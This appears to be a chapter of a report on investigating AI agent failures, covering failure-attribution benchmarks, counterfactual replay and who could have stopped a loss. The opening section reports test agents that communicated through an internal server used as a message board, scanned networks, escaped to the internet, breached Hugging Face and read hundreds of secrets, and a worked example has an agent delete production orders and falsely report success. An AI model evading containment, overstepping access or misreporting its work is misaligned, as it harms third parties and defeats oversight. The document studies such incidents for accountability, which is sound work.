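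Their account of what the agents did deserves considerable trust. They published the weaknesses in their evidence, and OpenAI repeated a test whose result showed that it had supplied too little. But their report can't establish that OpenAI acted reasonably, because the agreement kept them from examining that question. The shop and the harness maker could avoid some of these problems by specifying in their contract, before anything fails, who would choose an investigator and what each side could withhold.

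### OpenAI's chances to intervene

The public evidence about what OpenAI knew and when comes mainly from its own report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No response reported |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network; responders traced this to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
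| 5 July | After Artifactory failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Took the system offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaws it had found |
| 7 July | No new alert reported | Resumed the cybersecurity tests |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |

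The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The responders connected the scanning to the test and recognised the message board. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or appreciate why the agents' communication mattered. Important information had apparently not reached them.

On 5 July the company treated the problem as a security flaw in Artifactory. It repaired the flaw and reported it to the software's maker, but did not address the agents' tendency to look for another. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the outside internet again six minutes after midnight UTC.

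The detection on 19 July came too late to protect Hugging Face, which had shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. Stopping the runs sooner on 19 July could still have limited the damage to OpenAI. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first shutdowns, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of OpenAI's stores and took full control of one of its servers.

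OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made that estimate after studying the attack, so the estimate is weak evidence of how well the system would detect an unfamiliar one.

OpenAI's report does not include the text of the alert, the responders' messages, or the name of whoever had the authority to stop the run. An investigator would need all three to judge the advice given on 27 June. Whether stopping the run that day would have prevented the attack is a separate question, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face started work in July.

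## Finding the decisive step in a long transcript

Once the record is reliable, an investigator has to find the decisive step. The shop's run has only ten steps, but failed runs in published research have up to 130, and many contain several mistakes. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models can find the decisive step. The best systems now choose the same step as human experts in about half of short runs and fewer than 40% of long ones. They are too unreliable to decide who caused a loss, and even the experts sometimes disagree.

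### What makes a step decisive

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defined the task and introduced Who&When, the benchmark of 184 failed runs that Chen and colleagues later re-examined. The runs come from teams of agents that take turns, so an investigator has to identify both the responsible agent and the decisive step.

Their definition asks what would have happened if one action had been different. Let Z(τ) equal 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, leave everything before it unchanged, and call the resulting run τ(i,t). The mistake is decisive if:

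`Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0`

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one is the decisive step.

Which step was decisive depends on what counts as success. If the shop only wanted its production orders to survive, a staging-only credential at step 5 would have been enough. If success also requires the agent to delete the 200 test orders, that credential would only have produced an error, and the agent would still have needed the right address.

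Whether a step counts as decisive also depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this assumes a perfect continuation, so almost any early mistake could count as decisive, even one that the real agent would have repeated two steps later. Letting the same agent continue from the corrected step is more informative because it tests whether that one correction was enough.

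People who look for "the step where it went wrong" may have any of four things in mind:

| What they look for | Meaning | In the shop's run |
|---|---|---|
| First visible error | The first point at which the transcript itself shows a problem | Step 7: 40,000 rows, when the task concerned about 200 |
| Decisive step | The earliest step whose correction alone would have turned the failure into a success | Probably step 3: the wrong address in the runbook |
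| First unrecoverable step | The first step after which the agent can no longer reach the goal | Step 9: the deletion |
| Last harmful action | The final action that added to the damage | Step 9: the deletion |

Step 9 appears twice because a single command deleted everything. If the agent had deleted the orders in 40 batches, the first batch would have been the unrecoverable step and the last batch the final harmful action.

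The choice of step 3 as the decisive step is open to dispute, because the formal definition covers only mistakes by agents and the shop's agent did nothing wrong by reading the shop's own instructions. An expert who applied the definition strictly might instead choose step 7, where the agent had a reason to stop. That choice would shift attention from the shop to the companies that built the agent. The engineer's approval at step 8 would not qualify either, because he is not an agent.

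### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues tested three procedures in which a language model reads the log and names a step:

- **All at once.** The model reads the whole log and gives one answer.
- **Step by step.** The model sees the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it judges to be a mistake.
- **Repeated halving.** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then receives only that half, and continues until one step is left.

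The table gives their results with GPT-4o on the long runs in Who&When, which came from a system that people had designed by hand.

| Procedure | Average tokens per run | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 17,106 | 57.0% | 4.4% |
| Repeated halving | 34,659 | 44.0% | 6.9% |
| Step by step | 87,720 | 36.0% | 7.9% |
| All at once for the agent, then step by step | 149,177 | 57.0% | 12.3% |

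Halving uses about twice as many tokens as a single reading because the model reads the full log, then half of it, then a quarter, and so on, which adds up to almost two full logs. Reading step by step uses about five times as many tokens as a single reading.

Each procedure could miss the runbook in the shop's case. A model that read step by step would probably accept step 3, because nothing in the transcript so far shows that the address is wrong. With halving, the model would first choose between steps 1–5 and steps 6–10. The large count, the deletion and the false report are all in the second half, so it would probably choose that half and never see the runbook again. A model that read everything at once would still see the runbook, but in the tests this procedure was the worst at finding the exact step.

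Across the whole collection, the best procedure for finding the right agent succeeded in 53.5% of cases, and the best one for finding the right step succeeded in 14.2%. Accuracy fell as logs grew longer, and on runs of 93 to 130 steps, all three procedures almost never found the right step. These results are from early 2025, and newer models do much better.

### Scores since late 2025

The first large improvement came from training a model specifically for the task. AgenTracer, published in September 2025, is a small model by current standards, with 8 billion parameters. Its developers produced training labels by inserting faults into runs and by replaying runs with changes (*ReplayRCA*, 2026). *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) lists its published scores on Who&When. AgenTracer found the exact step in 42.9% of the 126 short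 runs when given the correct answer to the original task, and in 37.3% without it. On the 58 long runs it reached 20.7%. A later method, RAFFLES, reached 51.6% on the short runs.

General models have since caught up without special training. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested current models in October. GPT-5.6 Terra had the best step accuracy on short runs, at 52.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8 had the best on long runs, at 39.3%. These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so a single long run would change the long-run score by 3.6 percentage points. The ranking of the models is therefore much less certain than the overall improvement.

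Zheng and colleagues also tested whether models contain information about the faulty step that is missing from their answers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on runs with known labels. With the best prompt, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found the right step in 14.3% of short runs, while the probe on the same model found it in 47.6%. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity to connect the parts that seemed to locate the step with the parts that produce the answer, the accuracy of its own answers rose to 30.2%.

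The researchers' term for this, a "knows-but-won't-say" gap, is stronger than the evidence supports. The probe learned from labelled examples and the prompted model did not, so some of the difference may reflect how Who&When's annotators tend to choose steps. The researchers tried probes only on small open models, and an investigator using a commercial model usually has no access to its internal activity.

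### How AgentRx would flag step 7

Most of these methods give an answer without showing how the evidence led to it. AgentRx, a system developed mainly at Microsoft, lists specific violations that a person can check (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026, *AGENTRX*).

AgentRx converts the log into a standard format and then writes rules for the run. Some rules come from the tool descriptions and the organisation's policy document, if there is one, and others come from the task and what has happened so far. Each rule has a condition for when it applies and a test that the step must pass. Ordinary code runs simple tests, such as comparing two numbers, and a language model handles tests that need interpretation. Another language model, the judge, reads the violations and the transcript, then names the critical step and the type of failure.

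One of the paper's examples resembles the shop's case. An agent told a customer how many T-shirts were available, and AgentRx wrote a rule that recounted them from the tool's result. The two numbers did not match, so AgentRx logged a violation and attached the evidence. For the shop, a similar rule might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | The engineer's instruction in step 1 |
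| Condition | The agent has counted the rows it is about to delete |
| Test | The count is at most twice the number in the instruction |
| Evidence | "About 200" in step 1; 40,000 in the result at step 7 |
| Verdict | Violated |

The limit of twice the expected number is a guess at what "about" allows, but any limit below 200 times that number would have caught the problem.

The judge looks for the first step whose violation is enough to explain the failure. It would probably choose step 7, because the agent broke no rule at step 3. AgentRx could detect the wrong address only if it had the right one for comparison. If the shop supplied the outdated runbook as its policy document, AgentRx might write a rule that approved the production address and flagged the correct one.

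A second rule from the paper requires an agent to describe any change to an order, include the order number and get the customer's explicit consent before making the change. A version of this rule for databases would flag step 8, because the prompt "Delete test orders" did not name the database. But under the paper's version, the language model must ignore any criterion it cannot judge from the record and pass the step unless something clearly failed. The approval could therefore pass if the harness had not saved the prompt's wording. An investigator should treat a pass from such a rule as a lack of evidence against the step and check what the record contains.

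Barke and colleagues tested AgentRx on 170 failed runs with GPT-5 as the judge. In the table's baseline, GPT-5 reads the transcript without the rules or the checklist of failure types that AgentRx adds.

| Source of the failed runs | Number | Baseline | Best AgentRx version |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench: customer service for a simulated shop | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Flash: incidents in Microsoft's cloud services | 42 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
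| Magentic-One: web and file tasks | 44 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Nine other kinds of task | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

The paper's reported average improvement of 75% over earlier work is measured against a modified version of the Who&When method. The gains over the plain judge are smaller, and the table shows the best of several versions for each source. On Flash, the best version used only the checklist, not the violations. Flash runs have a median of three steps, so the high score on Flash doesn't show how well the method works on long transcripts.

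The violations can also mislead the judge. In one Magentic-One run, the agent that coordinated the others wrongly concluded that a PDF had downloaded and planned around it. AgentRx focused instead on a blocked request at step 51, which was a later consequence of that mistake. The cheaper version of AgentRx cost $0.18 per run, compared with $0.05 for the plain judge. That is cheap enough to use on a serious incident, and the list of violations is useful even if the judge picks the wrong one.

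### Planted errors and natural failures

Labeling errors by hand is slow and expensive, so some researchers insert errors into runs themselves, which tells them exactly where each error is. Zhao and colleagues describe the largest such collection, Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 runs drawn from 26 existing benchmarks and includes text, images and video.

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest accuracy on its text runs, finding the exact faulty step in 90.9% of 6,257 runs. The method represents each step by its words and short sequences of letters, and learns from labelled runs which features distinguish the faulty step from the others in the same run. It then scores each step and selects the one with the highest score.

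RecordRoute's accuracy was much lower on failures that arose naturally. It was 37.5% on the 126 short runs in Who&When and 27.1% on 218 runs from TraceElephant, which Chen and colleagues used to show that fuller logs improve accuracy. Duan and colleagues trained RecordRoute separately on each collection, and the collections of natural failures are far smaller, so a lack of training examples may explain some of the difference.

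Two other results suggest that planted errors are also easier to recognise. RecordRoute still found 86.8% of them when the researchers hid the task and masked the words that carried the content, so it may have relied partly on patterns left by the insertion method. On agent frameworks not seen in training, it found the right step in 49.0% of runs, slightly fewer than a rule that always picks the last step. Investigators should expect the scores for natural failures, because the errors in real incidents aren't planted.

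### Disagreement about the right answer

An accuracy score counts the experts' label as correct. For Who&When, three experts spent about 84 hours labelling 184 failures, or roughly 27 minutes per failure. They marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain, then discussed those cases until they agreed. Labelling was difficult partly because, when an agent failed to find something on a website, an expert had to visit the site to check whether the information was there. Several agents also often made mistakes, so the experts had to judge which mistake was the most serious.

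Barke and colleagues report much closer agreement, averaging 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They measured it on 30 runs, using shared guidelines and a fixed list of nine failure types, so the figure may reflect agreement on the type of failure more than on the exact step.

Barke and colleagues also relabelled some runs from Who&When and reached different answers. In one, a web-browsing agent could not download a PDF, and Who&When marked an early failure as decisive. Barke and colleagues pointed out that the system had recovered by passing the job to another agent, so they chose a later step, where that agent tried to open a file that did not exist. They define the decisive step as the first failure from which the agents did not recover, so both labels may be reasonable under slightly different definitions.

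Choosing one step also hides how many errors a run contains. Naagarajan and Streif found that in TRAIL, another collection, 81% of 143 runs had more than one labelled error, with an average of about four. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) lets annotators mark every step that contributed. That approach suits the shop's case better, because an investigator could list steps 3, 5, 7 and 8 without choosing one to blame.

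### The last-step shortcut

Naagarajan and Streif tested how often someone could identify the decisive step without reading the run. On three groups of failures from τ-bench, always choosing the last step was right in 67%, 88% and 96% of cases, which beat every other method they tested on those groups.

The rule worked because of how the researchers had labelled the runs. Most of these agents had failed by giving up, often after handing the customer to a human. No action in such a run makes the goal unreachable, so the run has no decisive step in the researchers' sense. By convention, they labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end.

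A larger set of 596 failures was replayed to look for an action after which the correct remaining steps could no longer produce the right result. Such an action was found in only 66 cases (11%). It tended to fall in the middle of the run, but guessing the best fixed position every time was hardly better than chance at locating it.

The shortcut is much weaker on other collections. Always naming the last step is right for only 12% of the long runs in Who&When, and always naming the first is right for 16% of the short ones. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend subtracting the score of the best fixed position from a method's accuracy:

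`lift = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best fixed position`

AgenTracer's best score on the short runs is 42.9%, a clear improvement of 27.0 percentage points over the 15.9% from always choosing the best fixed position. The best original Who&When result on the long runs is 8.6%, which is below the 12.1% from the same rule by about 3.4 points after rounding. Of ten published results compared this way, six were clearly better than the best fixed position.

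The researchers also found that a score can be low because the model and the annotators define "decisive" differently. A language model tended to choose an early cause, where the label marked the point at which the agent gave up. When they explained their convention to one model, its accuracy on one group rose from 41% to 85%. Anyone who asks an AI system for the decisive step should therefore define the term in the prompt and quote that definition beside the answer.

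In the shop's case, the rule would select step 10, the report of success, which came after the damage. The search that Naagarajan and Streif used would probably stop at step 9, the first action that made the goal unreachable, because the agent took a harmful action instead of giving up. Step 9 would be correct under their definition, but that result would still leave out the wrong address and the ignored count.

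### When the task itself is faulty

Some runs fail because of what people gave the agent, but all these methods assume that something in the run went wrong. Barke and colleagues attributed a third of the τ-bench failures to incomplete information from the user. In one run, the simulated customer never asked for an address change that was part of the assigned task.

AgentRx did not correctly identify any of these cases in Barke and colleagues' published comparison by failure type, with or without the list of violations. This matters for responsibility because a judge that never identifies incomplete instructions will blame something else, and most of its other options describe mistakes by the agent.

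The shop's problem does not fit the list of failure types. The engineer's instruction was clear, the tools worked, and the agent correctly read a document that was wrong. AgentRx allows an "inconclusive" answer, but its prompt tells the judge to use this sparingly. The judge would probably choose the agent's misinterpretation of the count at step 7. That is a real error, but the diagnosis would omit the shop's outdated runbook.

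Some tasks may be impossible from the start, as many of the ExploitGym tasks probably were. The choice of which runs to study can also exclude failures that the agent did not cause. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* excludes runs that failed only because of an infrastructure fault, which is sensible for testing methods but would be a serious omission in an investigation.

An investigator should therefore examine the task before examining the agent's steps. They can check whether the instruction was complete, the documents were correct, and the tools and permissions allowed a safe solution. A useful test is to give a competent person the same materials without telling them what happened. If that person also connects to production, the investigator should look more closely at the runbook. If they stop when they see 40,000 rows, the investigator should also look more closely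 at the agent's conduct at step 7.

### What a reader can assert before a replay

*VERSE* (2026) reports that reading a log identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the step that caused it. A short list of candidate steps is safer than a single answer. On the short runs in Who&When, RecordRoute's first choice matched the labelled step 37.5% of the time, but its top three included that step in 77.8% of runs.

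These tools are also more useful for finding patterns across many runs than for explaining a single failure. In the long Who&When runs, all three of the original reading procedures identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, even though they were usually wrong about the exact step. A harness maker could use such results to decide what to repair first, but they would be weak evidence about one customer's loss.

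For the shop, the limits would be roughly as follows, assuming that the transcript and the database host's log have passed the earlier checks.

| Statement | Can a reader assert it before a replay? |
|---|---|
| The runbook gave the production address as staging, and the agent connected to that address | Yes |
| The agent continued after a count about 200 times larger than the task implied | Yes |
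| The deletion at step 9 removed the orders | Yes, with the host's log |
| Step 3 was the decisive step | Only as a candidate, listed with steps 5 and 7 |
| A correct runbook would have saved the orders | Only as a likely explanation |
| The agent ignored the count because it trusted the runbook | No; written reasoning could show only that the model gave this explanation |

The fifth statement is very plausible, because the agent would have connected to a different database. But it describes a run that never happened, and the agent might have found another route to production. The title of *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which someone has to run the alternative before blaming an earlier step. Even if changing a step prevents the failure, *ReplayRCA* points out that the step need not be the earliest cause.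 For example, blocking the deletion at step 9 would have saved the orders without correcting the runbook.

At this stage, a careful investigator could report that the agent received a wrong address in step 3, had a credential that worked on production in step 5, and ignored a clear warning in step 7. The investigator could add that a change at any of these points might have prevented the loss.

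## Testing where the failure could have been stopped

The shop's transcript leaves three candidates for the decisive step: the outdated address in step 3, the broad credential in step 5 and the ignored count in step 7. To test them, an investigator can restart the agent from a saved point, change one thing and see what happens. This method, called counterfactual replay, can show whether a different action would have saved the orders, but not whether anyone was in a position to take that action, which depends on what each party knew and could do at the time.

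### Why order does not prove cause

The transcript shows that the agent read the runbook and then connected to production. It would show the same order if a settings file also contained the wrong address and would have sent the agent to production anyway. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (November 2026) that someone who only reads finished transcripts cannot tell a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it.

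They ran into this problem themselves when they asked which route had delivered the successful attacks in ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs built to test safety. Replies from simulated online services delivered 84.9% of those attacks, but 84.6% of the tasks they could classify used that route, so the high share is not by itself evidence that agents trust such replies too much. After they adjusted for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds ratio was 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02, which is consistent with no difference between routes.

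A harness maker could make the same mistake. If nine in ten deletions on the wrong database came after the agent had read a runbook, the company would learn little from that without also knowing how often agents read runbooks in runs that ended well.

### The replay procedure

A counterfactual replay has five stages:

1. Restore the files, databases and conversation to their state just before the chosen step.
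2. Verify that the restored state behaves like the original.
3. Replace one action and let the same agent continue on its own, several times.
4. Restore the same state again, repeat the original action and let the agent continue the same number of times.
5. Subtract the success rate in stage 4 from the success rate in stage 3.

Stage 4 is the control, an unchanged replay. A model's output varies, so an agent that failed once may succeed on a second attempt without any correction. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, ran replays with and without corrections on seven combinations of agent system and test. In one combination, unchanged replays turned 42.1% of failed runs into successes, and correcting an error added only 7.3 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. In another, 1.0% of failed runs succeeded when replayed unchanged, and correction added 46.2 points.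 In a third, only 36.7% of unchanged replays of successful runs succeeded again. A single success after a correction is therefore weak evidence that the correction made the difference.

*ReplayRCA*, a benchmark that Canale and Soulis published in October 2026, expresses the subtraction as a formula:

`ρ(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)`

Here t is the step, aₜ is the agent's original action, a′ is the replacement, and k is the number of continuations of each kind. Yⱼ equals 1 if continuation j succeeds and 0 if it fails. Canale and Soulis call the result "causal repair".

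Suppose an investigator restores the shop's run to the moment in step 7 when the count of 40,000 has just come back. In the original run, the agent carried on towards the deletion. The investigator replaces that action with a query that asks the server which environment it belongs to, and then lets the agent continue 20 times on a copy of the database. A run ends safely if every production order survives. In these invented figures, 18 of the 20 corrected runs end safely, against 4 of 20 unchanged ones:

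`18/20 − 4/20 = 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70`

The correction raises the success rate by 70 percentage points. Because the samples are small, the 95% interval runs from about 40 to 84 points, which shows that the correction helps but not precisely how much. *ReplayRCA* uses five continuations of each kind, so a single run changes a success rate by 20 points. Five are acceptable when researchers average over many failures, but an investigator with only one failure should run more.

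In the four safe unchanged runs, the agent noticed the problem without help, so the shop was somewhat unlucky as well as badly protected.

### Testing the other candidates

The investigator should repeat the test at steps 3 and 5, because a large gain at step 7 does not make it the decisive step. The error at step 3 was in the document, so the investigator would keep the agent's action and put the correct address in the result. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this kind of change a "healed history".

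Pakhomov and Nijkamp also describe a change that could test whether the agent trusted the runbook, which nobody can establish by reading the logs. The investigator keeps the misleading text the same but attributes it to a different source. They cite an experiment on short maths and logic problems in which researchers moved identical wrong claims between a model's own reasoning and other sources, and the rate of explicit corrections rose by 23 to 93 points. If the shop's agent stopped at 40,000 rows much more often when the address was attributed to an anonymous web page, the runbook's authority probably influenced the agent.

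Any one of several corrections may be enough to prevent the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles such cases with Shapley values, which average what each change adds across every possible sequence of the changes. Suppose a correct runbook, a staging-only credential and a pause at step 7 would each have saved the orders. In any sequence, the first change prevents the loss and the other two add nothing. Each change comes first in a third of the sequences, so each receives a third of the credit. These shares describe only causal contribution. So far, the method has passed tests on synthetic models with known answers, which provide weaker support than tests on real incidents.

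### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Canale and Soulis used replay to grade 13 AI models as investigators of agent failures. The failures came from a simulated back office for an online retailer, where small agents issued refunds, handled product recalls and corrected stock records. They kept 62 failures that recurred when the agent started over and that unchanged replays seldom fixed. Each investigator read a whole run (66 steps on average) and proposed one replacement action at one step.

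Grok 4.7 had the largest gain, 51.3 points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the smallest, 32.3 points, which rose to 47.4 when it could reason for longer. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so these results don't reliably rank the models. There were five failures that no model repaired, perhaps because those runs contained several independent mistakes.

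One run shows why the control has to start from the same step as the correction. The agent had paid a customer's refunds but sent either an incomplete email or none.

| Step changed | Replacement | Corrected runs that succeeded | Unchanged runs that succeeded | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up an order the agent had skipped | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 42 | Refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |
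| 43 | Send a better email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |

Seven models got the result in the last row. The proposal for step 42 made matters worse, though a reader might have found it plausible. An investigator should also ask for more than one diagnosis. When Canale and Soulis gave GPT-6 Luna the same 62 runs a second time, it chose the same step in only 74% of them.

In a second test, five models supervised runs in progress. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor was given the run so far and could replace that action, but only once per run. It was not told whether the run would fail, and the test included 25 runs that would have succeeded without intervention.

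Four of these models had also worked as investigators, so their ability to explain failures can be compared with their ability to prevent them on the same 62 cases. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 45.2 points when it explained failures afterwards but only 30.6 when it tried to prevent them, a significant difference. In 40% of the runs it intervened earlier than the step it had named as an investigator, and it usually made the agent look something up, which didn't stop the agent from repeating its mistake later. The other three models showed no detectable gap. One model out of four is limited evidence, but it is a good reason not to assume that a supervisor who can explain a failure afterwards could have prevented it.

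### What to restore and how to check it

Canale and Soulis could restore everything because they had built the whole environment. Before each intervention, their software repeated every earlier action and checked that each result matched the original exactly. An investigator of a real incident has to assemble the starting point from several records.

| What to restore | Where the shop might find it | What can go wrong |
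|---|---|---|
| The model's exact input | Saved requests | The harness kept only a summary |
| The model and its settings | The harness's log; the model developer | The developer has withdrawn or changed the model |
| The database and files | A snapshot from the host; file history | Nobody took a snapshot before staff made repairs |
| The state of running programs | Rarely saved | Login sessions, clocks or random numbers differ |
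| Replies from outside services | Saved tool results | A changed run asks a question that nobody recorded |

Snapshots can easily miss the state of running programs. Software usually draws "random" numbers from a fixed sequence determined by a starting value called the seed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from a simulated environment in which tool calls failed at random, then restored identical copies with the same seed as the original run. The copies diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 states when 5% of calls failed, and in 20 when 20% failed. The snapshots had not recorded how far the original run had got through the random sequence. Once the researchers restored that position too, the copies matched the original in all 24 states at both failure rates.

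Five copies of each state agreed with one another in all 24 cases, even where all five differed from the original run, so the obvious check of comparing copies would have missed the problem. Comparing outcomes would also have missed it, because the final result was always the same. An investigator therefore has to compare a restored run step by step with the original log. Because a fixed program chose the actions, the experiment does not show how often such differences would change a language model's behaviour.

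Liu and Lu (2026) obtained similar results with recorded runs of a real agent in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*. They reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. With the original settings, 42 runs reproduced the recorded outputs, database changes and test results. When they reset the random number generator before every interaction, 68 did. Most of the 26 extra runs had differed only in printed text, such as the expiry time of a login token. When they compared only the databases and test results, the gap between the two methods fell to four runs.

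A strict text comparison can therefore reject a good replay, and a replay that passes every check can still be faulty. In one case, two reconstructions had the same outputs, database rows and result, but after the researchers logged out of both, an older login token still worked in only one. A similar difference could spoil a replay of the shop's step 5, which depends on which credentials work.

Restoration can also fail silently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that copying a saved AppWorld database back into place raised no error but had no effect, because the program kept using a version in memory. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing for hidden differences by repeating the actions that originally came next and checking whether they produce the same results. In the shop's case, an investigator could rerun the recorded deletion on the restored copy and check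 that it removes 40,000 rows.

### Models that vary or disappear

An exact replay is usually impossible when the model runs on a provider's servers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial services can return different answers to the same request even at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token. Willison (2025) quotes the article's main explanation, that providers process requests in batches whose size varies with demand.

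*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that gpt-4o-mini, an older hosted model, gave different outputs about a quarter of the time, even with identical prompts and with settings meant to prevent variation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent a few requests to a hosted model with the same seed, at a setting that allows more variation, and none of the four answers matched. When they used a server they controlled, all 34 answers matched.

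Averaging over many continuations deals with this variation, provided the model stays the same. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) warns that providers may update a model without notice, and reports running the methods it compares on the same day. An investigator should likewise run changed and unchanged replays on the same day. Recorded settings can also stop working. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of 21 October 2026 rejects any request that sets a temperature.

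The retirement of models is a bigger obstacle. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and requests to a retired model fail. On 30 September 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on 30 November. Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS incident, will stay available until at least 5 February 2027. Claude Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, was guaranteed to stay available only until October, so Anthropic could retire it after giving notice.

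OpenAI normally gives six months' notice for its main models and three for specialised versions, but may retire a preview model with as little as two weeks'. GPT-5 and o3 are due to shut down on 11 December 2026. These periods are much shorter than most lawsuits, so a party that may need a replay should run it early. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated access after a shutdown.

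A retired model may still exist. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that define a model) of its public models for at least as long as the company lasts, so it could run a replay after customers lose access. An opponent in a lawsuit would reasonably want an independent observer. A newer model is a poor substitute because it might stop at 40,000 rows when the original would not.

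### Systems that nobody can rewind

Bang and colleagues point out that live websites and operating systems often cannot be reset. For example, nobody can return the Philadelphia police website and its visitors to 18 July. An investigator can build a stand-in that returns the recorded replies, but it works only while the agent makes the same requests. Once a changed action leads to a new request, someone has to invent the reply. The result then depends partly on the invented reply, so a report should identify which reply was invented.

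The shop's case is easier because the host can load a snapshot onto an isolated server. That server must have no working credentials and no route to the real production database. In the invented figures, 16 of the 20 unchanged replays delete the orders again.

### Stop points in the shop's run

A successful replay shows that a better action existed. To count as a stop point, a moment must also have a named party who could have prevented the harm with the information and powers they had at the time. For each possible stop point, an investigator should ask who could have acted, what they knew, what they could have done, how long they had, and whether acting would have worked.

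| Moment | Who could act | What they knew | What they could do | Time available | Would it have worked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run: runbook | The employee who maintained it | The new addresses, if anyone had passed them on | Correct the text | From the change of address until the run | Probably; a replay with the correct address can test it |
| Before the run: credential | The shop's administrator | That one credential opened both databases | Issue one for staging only | From its creation until the run | Yes, unless the agent found another credential |
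| Before the run: deletion limit | The harness maker | That agents can delete far more than a user asked for | Block or question unusually large deletions | The product's whole development | Yes, if the limit covered this command |
| Step 7 | The agent | "About 200" in the task; 40,000 in the count | Stop, ask or check the server | No known limit | Usually: 18 of 20 safe, against 4 of 20 |
| Step 8 | The engineer | Three words on the prompt, plus anything else he had seen | Refuse, or look for details | As long as the prompt stayed open | Refusing would have stopped this command |
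| Step 9 | The database host | A valid credential and a deletion command | Delay the deletion or keep a copy | Under a second, unless it had a rule ready | Yes, if the host had such a protection |
| After step 10 | The shop and the host | Nothing until someone missed the orders | Restore a backup | Until the backup expired | Depends on the backups |

The agent appears in the table because a change in its behaviour could have prevented the loss. The companies that trained the model and wrote the harness could influence that behaviour only before the run began.

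The investigator should fill in the third column from what was visible at each moment, not from the finished transcript. Zhao and colleagues separate what an auditor can ask before, during and after a run, and the same separation helps when judging people. The count of 40,000 belongs in the engineer's row only if the harness displayed it and he had a fair chance to see it. Whether he had that chance depends on how his screen was laid out, which the transcript may not record.

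A party may also have had more time than it used. The engineer answered the prompt in four seconds, but he may have had an hour before it expired. If the harness instead cancelled unanswered requests after ten seconds, his quick reply would look more reasonable.

The parties with the most time to prevent the deletion had the fewest signs of danger. The runbook's maintainer may have had months to correct it but no reason to check it, while the clearest warning appeared at step 7, moments before the deletion.

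### When an alarm comes too late

The last chance to prevent a loss depends on what people can do about it. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured this with simulated robot arms. They saved each run at regular intervals, then restored every saved point and tried two responses. The robot either continued immediately or first ran a fixed recovery routine that paused, sometimes released the object, and pulled the arm back.

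They define the recoverability horizon as the latest saved point at which the best available response is likely enough to succeed:

`H = max { t : V(t) ≥ τ }`

V(t) is the chance of success with the best response available at point t, and τ is the minimum chance required, which the researchers mainly set at one half. If no point meets that minimum, the run has no horizon.

In one group of 66 failures, 14 had a recoverable point if the robot could only continue. With the recovery routine added, 34 did, and the typical horizon moved from step 44 to step 64 of the 220 allowed. But in another group, with a deliberately weakened robot, 50 of 51 failures had a recoverable point when the robot continued, and only 43 did with the routine.

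The last recoverable point could also pass before anything looked wrong. In the runs where the robot simply continued and later dropped the object, that point typically came 34 steps before the drop, so an observer who judged by the visible accident would have placed it too late.

Each real alarm system in the study went off after the horizon in more than half of the recoverable failures in which it sounded, when the robot could only continue. With one of the two robot models, alarms at random moments were also late about 73% of the time. A late alarm may therefore mean that the chance to recover was short, not that the alarm was poor. An investigator should work out how early any monitor could have given an alert before criticising one for being late.

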